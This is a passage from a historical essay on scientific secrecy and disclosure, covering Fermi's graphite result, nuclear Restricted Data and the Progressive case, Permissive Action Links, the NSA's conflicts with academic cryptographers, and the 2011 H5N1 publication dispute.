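In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

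The German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941 and found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The usual explanation is that their graphite was impure. Boron, a common impurity, absorbs slow neutrons so strongly that one boron atom among 200,000 carbon atoms roughly doubles the absorption. Graphite that looks very pure to a chemist can therefore be useless in a reactor. Szilard already knew about the boron problem. Bothe and Jensen dated their report 20 January, and one week later the National Bureau of Standards wrote to Szilard about ways to remove boron from a graphite block he had sent.

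The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi's number had appeared in print. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that the Germans rejected graphite deliberately, not through a simple mistake, and that the decision was rational given the materials they had and their other wartime priorities. Other evidence supports this. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out in 1941 that boron could explain the bad result, and the army appears to have judged that pure enough graphite would cost too much when it could get heavy water from Norway.

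If the Germans knew about the boron, they would have learned less from Fermi's number than Weart supposed, though they could still have learned that purifying graphite was worth the expense. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed an industry to make and separate plutonium, and in 1942 its leaders decided against anything on the scale of the American project. MIRI's judgement that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone, seems about right, but the evidence that secrecy about graphite decided who got the bomb is weak.

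Keeping Fermi's number secret also misled friendly scientists. The French team preferred heavy water, and after some of its members escaped to England, the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. The number was a property of carbon, not applied military research. Any physicist with a strong neutron source might have measured it, and its most immediate use was in building a reactor. A policy of keeping basic science open and withholding only weapons work would have required publishing the number, unless the policy made an exception for wartime.

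### Information that is secret from the start

The Smyth Report came out in August 1945, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It explained the general physics and the organisation of the project to the public but left out the details of how the bombs worked. A year later Congress replaced wartime secrecy with a permanent law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a new category of information called Restricted Data. This category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing the material for them and on using that material to generate power. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

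Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, mainly because it wanted to share more with allies and have private companies build nuclear power stations. The new version explicitly added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data. It also told the Commission to keep reviewing Restricted Data and release what it could without undue risk. In 1955 the United States and other countries published a lot of information about reactors at a United Nations conference in Geneva, but weapon designs stayed secret.

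Restricted Data differs from the ordinary system of classification under presidential orders in nearly every step.

| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | A presidential order | An Act of Congress |
| How information becomes secret | An official decides to classify it | It is secret as soon as it exists, if it fits the definition |
| Whose information it covers | Information that the government owns, controls or had produced for it | Anybody's, as the government reads the Act |
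| How it becomes public | An official declassifies it, or a set period ends | Officials decide to remove it from the category |

Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". If a physicist with no clearance or government money works out a new hydrogen bomb design at home, the design is Restricted Data under the government's interpretation, even before any official has heard of it. The physicist may not publish it if he or she has reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or give another country an advantage. There is a case for this rule when weapons are so destructive, because a system that waits for an official to notice a dangerous design will always be late when the designer is outside the government.

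The definition covers all data on the subject, including data that are old, obvious or already in a library, so officials have to decide which information they will try to suppress. In 1950 the Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American* by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb. The magazine removed some passages, and the printers destroyed 3,000 copies that contained them. The magazine's editor complained that the information was already public. That dispute never reached a court, but a similar one did in 1979.

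### The *Progressive* case

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, commissioned a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, to write an article on the hydrogen bomb. Without access to secret documents, he pieced together how the bomb works by reading encyclopaedias and other public sources, touring weapons factories, and interviewing people in the industry. He and the magazine's editors opposed nuclear weapons and wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about them.

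In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb explodes first, and its energy sets off a second stage containing fusion fuel. The secret was how to compress and ignite that fuel before the first explosion blew everything apart. Morland explained that radiation from the first stage travels ahead of the blast and drives the compression. He got some details wrong, but he had the main idea. His article gave no dimensions or engineering drawings from which anyone could build a bomb.

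Early in 1979 the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work, and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government went to court. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article on 9 March, then issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that kept the ban in place while the case continued.

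The magazine argued that Morland had used only public sources and that the First Amendment, which protects the freedom of the press, rules out such orders in nearly all cases. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government answered that some of Morland's ideas had never appeared together in public, and that Restricted Data remained secret even if someone worked it out independently. Warren agreed that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. He considered the Pentagon Papers case different because those documents were historical, and because a statute allowed injunctions in Morland's case. He also thought that wrongly allowing the article, which could contribute to a nuclear war, would be a much worse mistake than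 wrongly stopping it, which would restrict free speech for a time.

The secrecy then began to fail. In May a researcher working for the defence found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified them by mistake and took them back. Warren kept his order in place. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter to a senator with his own account of the design and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day because stopping Morland now had little point, and *The Progressive* published his article in its November issue.

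The appeals court had heard arguments but never ruled, so courts still haven't settled the main constitutional question of whether Congress can make a private person's own work secret from the moment it is created. The government won an injunction, and the lawsuit delayed the article by about half a year before the magazine published it. Anyone who followed the case could also infer that Morland was largely right, since the government would hardly have fought so hard over a wrong design. The engineering details of actual warheads, by contrast, have mostly stayed secret for decades, because they come from tests and factories and a journalist can't find them in an encyclopaedia.

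### A coded lock on the bomb

The same laws covered devices that make nuclear weapons safer to own. The most important is the Permissive Action Link, or PAL, a lock that prevents people from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until they enter the right code. According to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), it is meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, allies, and American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure.

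The United States originally wanted a safety lock because, in the late 1950s, it had placed nuclear weapons with the forces of other NATO countries in Europe, under American guard. Members of Congress inspected the sites in late 1960 and recommended electronic devices to improve control. One of their advisers was Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. *The White House's National Security Action Memorandum No. 160 (1962)*, dated 6 June, records President Kennedy's decision to buy such devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

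The first PALs were little more than combination locks in a weapon's control or firing system. Later ones are much harder to bypass. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) describes the device as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. The right code starts a timer for arming and detonation. After a fixed number of wrong codes, most of the switches disable themselves, and some set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. The designers bury the switch deep inside the weapon so that a thief cannot simply cut it out and connect the wires.

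### What the Soviet Union learned

American officials had reason to want Soviet weapons locked. A missile fired by a Soviet officer without orders would probably hit the United States or an ally, and the American response could start a full nuclear war. Historians later learned that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, apparently without coded locks, that local commanders might have been physically able to fire without Moscow's approval.

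Accounts differ on what the United States then disclosed. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that it shared "basic designs" with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The best-documented disclosure was more modest and public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks in a speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. He presented them as an example of restraint in military decisions. A journal printed the speech the following year, so Soviet officials could read it. American officials or scientists may have told their Soviet counterparts more in private, but the public evidence for this is thin.

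The two accounts may be closer than they look, because explaining the idea behind a device as simple as the early PAL is not much different from giving a basic design. A competent weapons engineer can design one after hearing that a coded switch in the firing circuit must close before the weapon can work. In 2007 American officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had shared ideas about such safeguards but not the technologies. The details it withheld included the codes, the circuits, the position of the switch in each warhead and the methods of resisting tampering. Soviet engineers would have learned something from the last two about how American warheads were built, and perhaps how to defeat the locks on a stolen one.

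It is hard to say how much difference the disclosure made. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control over their officers, and might well have developed locks without hearing about the American ones. Locks can also make a government more comfortable sending nuclear weapons to exposed places. That was partly their purpose in NATO, where they made it easier to leave American bombs with allied forces. If Soviet leaders reasoned the same way, better locks might have reduced the danger from each weapon while increasing the number of weapons in the field.

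### Measuring each other's explosions

The two countries cooperated much more closely in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1988 the treaty had still not entered into force, largely because the American government doubted that it could detect Soviet violations. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the shaking it causes, but explosions of the same size produce different readings in different kinds of rock.

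American officials preferred to measure the size of an explosion at the test site. Their method used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how fast the cable got shorter. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster, so this rate indicates the explosion's size. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The hosts also made their own measurements, and seismic stations recorded both tests, so that the two sides could compare methods.

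The visitors needed to learn only the size of the explosion, but a cable so close to a bomb can also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about its design. The detailed rules that the two governments agreed on in 1990 therefore let the host use equipment that blocked such signals, and limited what the visitors could bring and where they could put it. The treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues mention the experiment as a case in which rivals worked together on verification and made arms control easier. It took far more negotiation than the PAL speech, and more trust, since foreign scientists had to stand on a secret test site.

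### Later help to France, China and Pakistan

The United States became more cautious about sharing PALs as other countries acquired nuclear weapons, for both military and legal reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts help with nuclear weapons and recognises as nuclear powers only countries that had tested one before 1967. American law adds further limits.

American scientists helped France anyway, in secret talks on improving French warheads that began in the early 1970s. Under a method that officials called negative guidance, the French described their plans and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. This let the Americans correct French mistakes without handing over a design, although the French could learn a good deal from a long enough series of answers. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia both declassified some warhead information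 to exchange safety and security measures faster.

In the early 1990s the Clinton administration refused to share PALs with China because its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked.

American officials argued at least twice about whether to offer Pakistan PALs, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to, because they thought Pakistan's weapons were among the most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department officials and others replied that this would break the treaty and American law, and some feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Bush administration instead spent almost 100 million dollars over six years on training and on equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. Pakistan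 often would not show the Americans where or how it used the equipment, since that could reveal where its weapons were. It also worried that American locks might contain a secret switch that would let Washington turn the weapons off.

Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times’s Three-Year Silence on Pakistan’s Nukes* (2007) explains that officials could often legally share equipment that also had uses outside nuclear weapons, such as fences and detectors. They could not share equipment whose only use was in a weapon, even if its purpose was to make the weapon safer. They could therefore share a helicopter, which an army can use for almost anything, but not a PAL, which has no use except protecting nuclear weapons.

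Agnew, by then a former director of Los Alamos, told Sanger and Broad that the legal objection was "nonsense" and that every country with nuclear weapons should get help with locks, including Iran if it built any. Others doubted that the refusal was complete. NBC News had reported in 2004 that the United States was helping Pakistan develop authorisation codes. Its producer, Robert Windrem, told Columbia Journalism Review that American and Pakistani officials had held "table top" discussions on how PALs work, and that a country able to build a nuclear weapon could then easily build the locks. In *No PALs For Paks*, the weapons expert Lewis (2007) read the *New York Times* article as a definite no. The article rules out transferring devices more clearly than it does conversations, so both reports could be true. George Bunn, a lawyer who had helped draft the treaty, thought its text was unclear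 on such conversations but was fairly confident that other rules prohibited them.

The public could not easily join this argument, because the *New York Times* had known about the programme for more than three years but had held the story at the government's request. The government said early disclosure could hurt the effort to secure the weapons, which may have been true, given how sensitive American involvement was in Pakistan. But holding the story kept readers from learning that officials disagreed about whether to share the locks and whether the law allowed it.

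### Why the lock could be shared

The early PAL was unusually easy to share because its principle had almost nothing to do with how a warhead works. McNaughton could tell a university audience that a bomb would not go off without a code, and reveal nothing about the explosives, the nuclear material or how the two fit together. In the earlier model, the lock had a large safety value *s* and a military value *m* close to zero. Fermi's measurement of carbon was the opposite kind of result, because a rival could learn how to build a reactor from that one number, and it had no harmless part that could be published separately.

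Later PALs were harder to separate from the weapon. A switch that resists tampering has to fit closely into a particular warhead, so an engineer who helps another country install one will probably see that country's design and reveal something about their own country's. The refusals to help China and Pakistan therefore make more sense for these devices than for a lecture on the general idea. But officials could still have offered general advice and let the other country do the engineering, as they had done with France.

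The other condition was that each side gained from the other's having the lock. A Soviet PAL protected Americans from a Soviet officer acting alone, even if the Soviet government remained hostile. The Soviets also needed no American involvement after the first explanation, which mattered because their government would never have let a rival touch its bombs. Pakistan's fear of a hidden off switch shows that a country can reject a rival's device when it might have accepted an explanation. People who propose sharing AI safety methods with China cite the PAL as a precedent, and the comparison is strongest for methods that the other side can build and check for itself.

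## Cryptography: academic publication against the National Security Agency

An encryption method is also a lock, but sharing it with a rival is much harder than sharing the lock on a nuclear weapon, because it can protect any message. A hostile army can hide its orders with the same theorem that a bank uses to protect its payments. In the earlier model, *s* and *m* are both high, and nobody can separate them.

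The US National Security Agency (NSA) both deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, it and its foreign counterparts did nearly all serious research on ciphers. Then banks and government offices began to keep their records on computers and send them over telephone lines, and university researchers started to design ciphers for civilians.

The most important of these researchers were Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University, who published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they have to exchange it safely beforehand. In a public-key system, each person has two related keys and publishes only one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can read it. Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*,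 called public-key cryptography the most revolutionary idea in the field since the Renaissance.

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method of public-key encryption, now called RSA. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and transmits the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver, whose private key is 7, raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves the original 4 as the remainder. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real systems multiply prime numbers so large that nobody knows how to factor the product in a reasonable time.

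### The letter of July 1977

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that its articles and talks on cryptography might break the rules on arms exports. Those rules listed cryptographic devices as munitions, alongside guns and warships. According to Kahn, they also covered unclassified technical information about the devices, and they counted sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Read literally, the rules required a professor to get permission before giving a talk on ciphers if even one foreign student would be in the audience.

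Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. He seems to have acted alone. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee accepted that he had written on his own initiative, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also treats the warning as unofficial. However, according to a declassified NSA history, Meyer had already argued inside the agency for using the arms rules in this way, and officials were considering it as one of several ways to keep cryptography from becoming public.

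Although the letter had no official backing, it led IEEE officials to urge authors to clear their papers with the government, and MIT to stop mailing out a report on public-key cryptography for a while. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) describes how Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Hellman accepted that secrecy about ciphers had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed good ciphers too. To avoid trouble, he had asked the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff had refused to tell him.

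Schwartz thought publication was legal. Neither the presidential order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act covered Hellman's work, and a prosecution under the arms export law might fail because of the First Amendment. He promised that Stanford would defend Hellman in court, but said that if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you." Two of the papers were by graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, whom the university might have had more trouble defending. They wanted to give the talks anyway, but after speaking to their families they let Hellman do it while they stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, reports that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms rules to publications was unconstitutional.

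### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The government had more power over inventors who wanted a patent. A 1951 law made permanent the Patent Office's wartime power to keep inventions secret. According to a U.S. congressional report, 4,109 secrecy orders were in force at the start of 1978. Most concerned work by government employees and contractors, who had little reason to complain in public.

In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office wrote to him that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reason or end date for the secrecy order, and it did not mention that the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed an appeal. The university's chancellor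 protested that the order had a chilling effect on academic freedom.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, replied that applying for a patent suggested a wish for profit, and that nobody would have ordered Davida to keep quiet if he had published in a journal. Kahn thought this avoided the question, because if Davida's mathematics could harm American codebreaking, it could do so just as well if published in a journal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978.

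Around the same time, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a voice scrambler that a group of inventors in Seattle hoped to sell for about 100 dollars. The NSA had been divided over the order, according to a declassified article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's research staff and the staff who protected American communications thought secrecy was pointless because the scrambler used techniques that were already public. The staff who intercepted foreign communications wanted an order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The government lifted this order too, in October, after press coverage and letters from a senator. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA explained that the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

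### Inman's appeal for a compromise

Inman had become director on almost the same day that Meyer sent his letter. He asked a group of senior officials what to do about public cryptography, and they gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for a new law, or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. The officials who wanted to do nothing feared that any public argument would prompt other countries, especially poorer ones, to buy better cipher machines.

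Inman first sought legislation. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison sentences of up to five years for people who disobeyed. The bill made no progress because Congress and the Carter administration were trying to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

Inman then went to Berkeley to meet professors, most of whom distrusted him. They talked past each other for an hour, until the vice-chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth and publication did endanger national security, and to say how they would deal with it. The discussion then turned to compromises. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by any NSA director. He said he worried that the government had too little power over private cryptography, while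 some people worried that it had too much.

The NSA also tried to influence who paid for research. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, that publishing the likely results of two proposals, one by Adleman and one by Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to discuss paying for the work instead. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify his results. The foundation funded both proposals, but Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

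### Voluntary review before publication

The Berkeley meeting led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered making authors submit all cryptography papers to the agency, but rejected the idea, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, as none of them had asked for a security clearance to find out.

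In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system instead. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, the author and the journal could ignore the advice. The system was much weaker than the wartime committee on uranium papers, where the journals had agreed to follow the reviewers' decisions.

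Hellman had come to accept that the government had a legitimate interest, and he voted for the plan. Davida alone voted against it. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge applicable to actual systems, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. His best example was complexity theory, the study of how hard mathematical problems are to solve. "How are you going to clamp down on complexity theory?" he asked Kahn. Mathematicians work in the field for reasons unrelated to codes, but turning one of its theorems into a cipher can be trivial.

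By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a problem in two, both of which it settled with the authors. The agency once helped Shamir get a secrecy order on one of his patent applications lifted. It was still uneasy, because a journal could accept a paper while the agency was reading it. It worried most that a "blockbuster", its term for a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through.

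The system lasted about ten years. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had already listed the unusual conditions that made it workable: a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood the subject because it used it every day. It is hard to tell whether the reviews protected anything, since the two problem papers show only that a few authors were willing to make changes, and authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit.

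### *Bernstein* and the end of strict export control

The NSA had lost control of publication, but the export rules still gave the government much power over software. A company could describe a strong cipher in a journal and still need a licence to export a program that used it. In the 1990s companies could generally export only programs with short keys, often of 40 bits, which give about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message from an export version of the Netscape web browser by trying possible keys. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so the export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States.

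A published program was hard to classify as either research or a product. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint. The export rules did not restrict the hash function, so Snuffle was a small demonstration of Davida's point. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish the program, and officials told him it was a munition and he needed a licence. The next year they gave the same answer for a set of items that included his paper explaining the method.

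Bernstein sued in 1995, and the government then said that the code needed a licence but the paper never had. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other as well as to run computers. She later struck down the licensing rules as applied to source code, because officials could refuse a licence without firm standards, a deadline or court review. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case.

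The larger panel never ruled, because the government changed the rules in January 2000. Companies could now export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length after a single government review, and programmers could put freely available source code online if they notified the government. Patel dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. As in the *Progressive* case, the government avoided a final ruling, this time by giving up most of the restriction. The old rules were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the weak export keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

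### Public-key cryptography in secret

The NSA had a particular reason to be alarmed by RSA. According to the agency's own history, British government cryptographers had discovered the method about five years before the MIT team and still regarded it as secret.

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He got the idea from a wartime American report on telephone security, in which the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that only the receiver can understand the caller. Ellis did not know any mathematical operation that would do the same for written messages. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it within a day, with a method nearly identical to RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found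 a close equivalent of the Diffie–Hellman method.

GCHQ made little use of these discoveries, partly because computers of the time were too slow to run them conveniently. None of the three men could disclose their work when Stanford and MIT published. Kahn had heard a rumour by 1979 that the NSA had invented something similar, but GCHQ did not release the papers until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

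Secrecy therefore gave the method's owners a lead of three or four years, during which they hardly used it. It may also have slowed them down. Cocks solved the problem within a day of learning about it, but it had taken three years to reach him. The MIT team read Diffie and Hellman's open paper and had an answer within about a year. These two cases fit Kantrowitz's claim that closed institutions do worse at real invention, but they can't prove it.

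The NSA could not use its secret knowledge to steer outside research either. Its staff had reviewed Rivest's application for the grant that helped fund RSA, but returned it without comment because its wording was too general for them to see where the work might lead. The agency later used RSA in its own secure telephones.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which set computer standards for the US government, asked companies to propose a cipher for unclassified data. The best proposal came from IBM, and in 1977 a modified version became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Banks in many countries used it for decades.

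The NSA had worked with IBM on the cipher's design. It helped strengthen the S-boxes, tables that replace one short string of bits with another, but it also tried to weaken the cipher by cutting the key from 64 bits to 48. IBM and the agency settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key. Trying every 48-bit key would have taken 1/65,536 as much.

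IBM and the NSA did not explain how they chose the S-boxes, and critics suspected a trapdoor that would let the agency read messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and found no improper influence, and its *Unclassified Summary* called on Congress to clarify the federal role in public cryptology. In 1979, Inman called the charge of tampering to weaken the cipher "totally false". Stanford Magazine calls his denial misleading at best, given what the NSA's history later revealed about the key.

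The reason for the secrecy became public after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*, a general way of attacking ciphers, in 1990. It works by following the difference between two messages through the cipher. DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in 16 rounds, and in each round it mixes in part of the key by flipping some of the bits. Suppose two pieces of text are 1011 and 1001, which differ only in the third bit. If the key is 0110, the cipher flips the second and third bits of both, giving 1101 and 1111. These still differ only in the third bit, so an attacker can know the difference without knowing the key.

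The S-boxes are meant to disturb such differences, but no table can do this perfectly evenly, so for any input difference, some output differences occur more often than others. In DES, the most useful pattern returns to its original form after two rounds about once in 234 tries. The attacker needs this to happen six times in a row to get close enough to the end of the cipher, and the chance of that is about 1 in 234⁶, or roughly 1 in 2⁴⁷. When a pair of messages does follow the predicted path, only certain values of part of the key are consistent with the final output. The attacker encrypts a huge number of pairs and looks for the key values that fit best.

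By 1992 Biham and Shamir had an attack on the full DES cipher that needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker. The victim would have to encrypt all of them, roughly a million gigabytes of text, with a single key. In practice it was easier to try all the keys. DES resisted the attack remarkably well, and Biham and Shamir found that many small changes to its S-boxes made it much weaker.

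In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the technique in 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. He said IBM had kept the technique secret after talking to the NSA, because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries.

The secret therefore lasted about 16 years. DES users partly benefited from it throughout, because a government can put a secret finding into a public product without explaining it. Designers of other ciphers had no such help. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and differential cryptanalysis broke its standard version with only a few thousand chosen messages. The secrecy also damaged trust. Critics suspected that the changes to the S-boxes and the key had both weakened DES, and for years outsiders could not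 tell that only the key change had.

### Whether the agency's fears came true

The NSA feared that open research would lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers it couldn't break, or to notice that their existing ones were weak. It also feared that open research would endanger American codes. Wallerstein reported that some American cipher equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030, so a published discovery could expose machines that would take years to replace.

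Foreign governments reacted slowly, as Kahn had predicted. He pointed out that Japan had kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. Several countries kept theirs after two NSA defectors named them in 1960 as countries whose codes the agency could read. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that other countries had adopted the new ideas much more slowly than he expected, and that the harm was smaller than he had feared. Hellman added that people who did use strong ciphers often made mistakes that an intelligence agency could exploit.

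Inman was judging his own decisions decades later, and the records that would show what the NSA lost are mostly secret. His fear also seems more justified over a longer period. By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used cipher in the world, despite the export controls, and in the 2010s phones and messaging services began to encrypt conversations by default, including those of criminals and foreign officials. The agency was probably right that publication would eventually reduce the intelligence it could collect, but wrong about how soon this would happen.

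The benefits to civilians are easier to see. Public-key methods let people buy things safely on the internet from sellers they had never met. Outsiders also found weaknesses that officials had played down or missed. In 1976, critics said that a machine costing about $9 million could break DES by trying every key. In 1998, a civil liberties group built one for less than $250,000, and it found a key in under three days.

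In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority recover the key. The NSA designed the system and kept its cipher classified. A small panel of invited experts examined the cipher and thought it strong. But a report by the computing society ACM (1994) describes how Matthew Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, working only from public material, found a flaw in the mechanism for official access, using a test that the panel had not been asked to make. A user could send a false version of the data that officials needed, and another Clipper chip would accept it as genuine.

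The government chose the replacement for DES publicly. In 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world, and it published them so that competitors could attack each other's work. A Belgian design won in 2000. In 2003 the NSA, which had once tried to keep cipher research out of the journals, approved the Belgian cipher for protecting Top Secret information.

Inman changed his mind too. After hackers stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he became as worried about weak security in private companies as Hellman had been in the 1970s. He told Stanford Magazine that if he were director again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

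## Bird flu research: the attempt to publish with details removed

The voluntary review of cryptography papers led to few disputes. Biologists had a much bigger dispute in 2011 over two papers on bird flu. The US government asked two journals to print the conclusions without the details and planned to give the details to vetted scientists and health officials. It dropped the request four months later, and the journals published both papers with the details.

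H5N1 is a strain of influenza that kills large numbers of birds. In 2011 it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it was often fatal when it did infect them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites a count of 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, of which 340 (59 per cent) were fatal. The paper also reports that the virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high, because hospitals see only the severe cases, while others defended it.

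Nobody knew whether bird flu could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin studied this in ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for humans. Both groups, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, concluded that it could. This was a useful warning for health authorities, but the papers contained details that might help someone make such a virus. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta and, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

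### The advice of December 2011

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. Its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

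NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) reported on 20 December that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board also advised the authors to explain the work's public health purpose and their safety precautions. The government passed this on as a non-binding recommendation and said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

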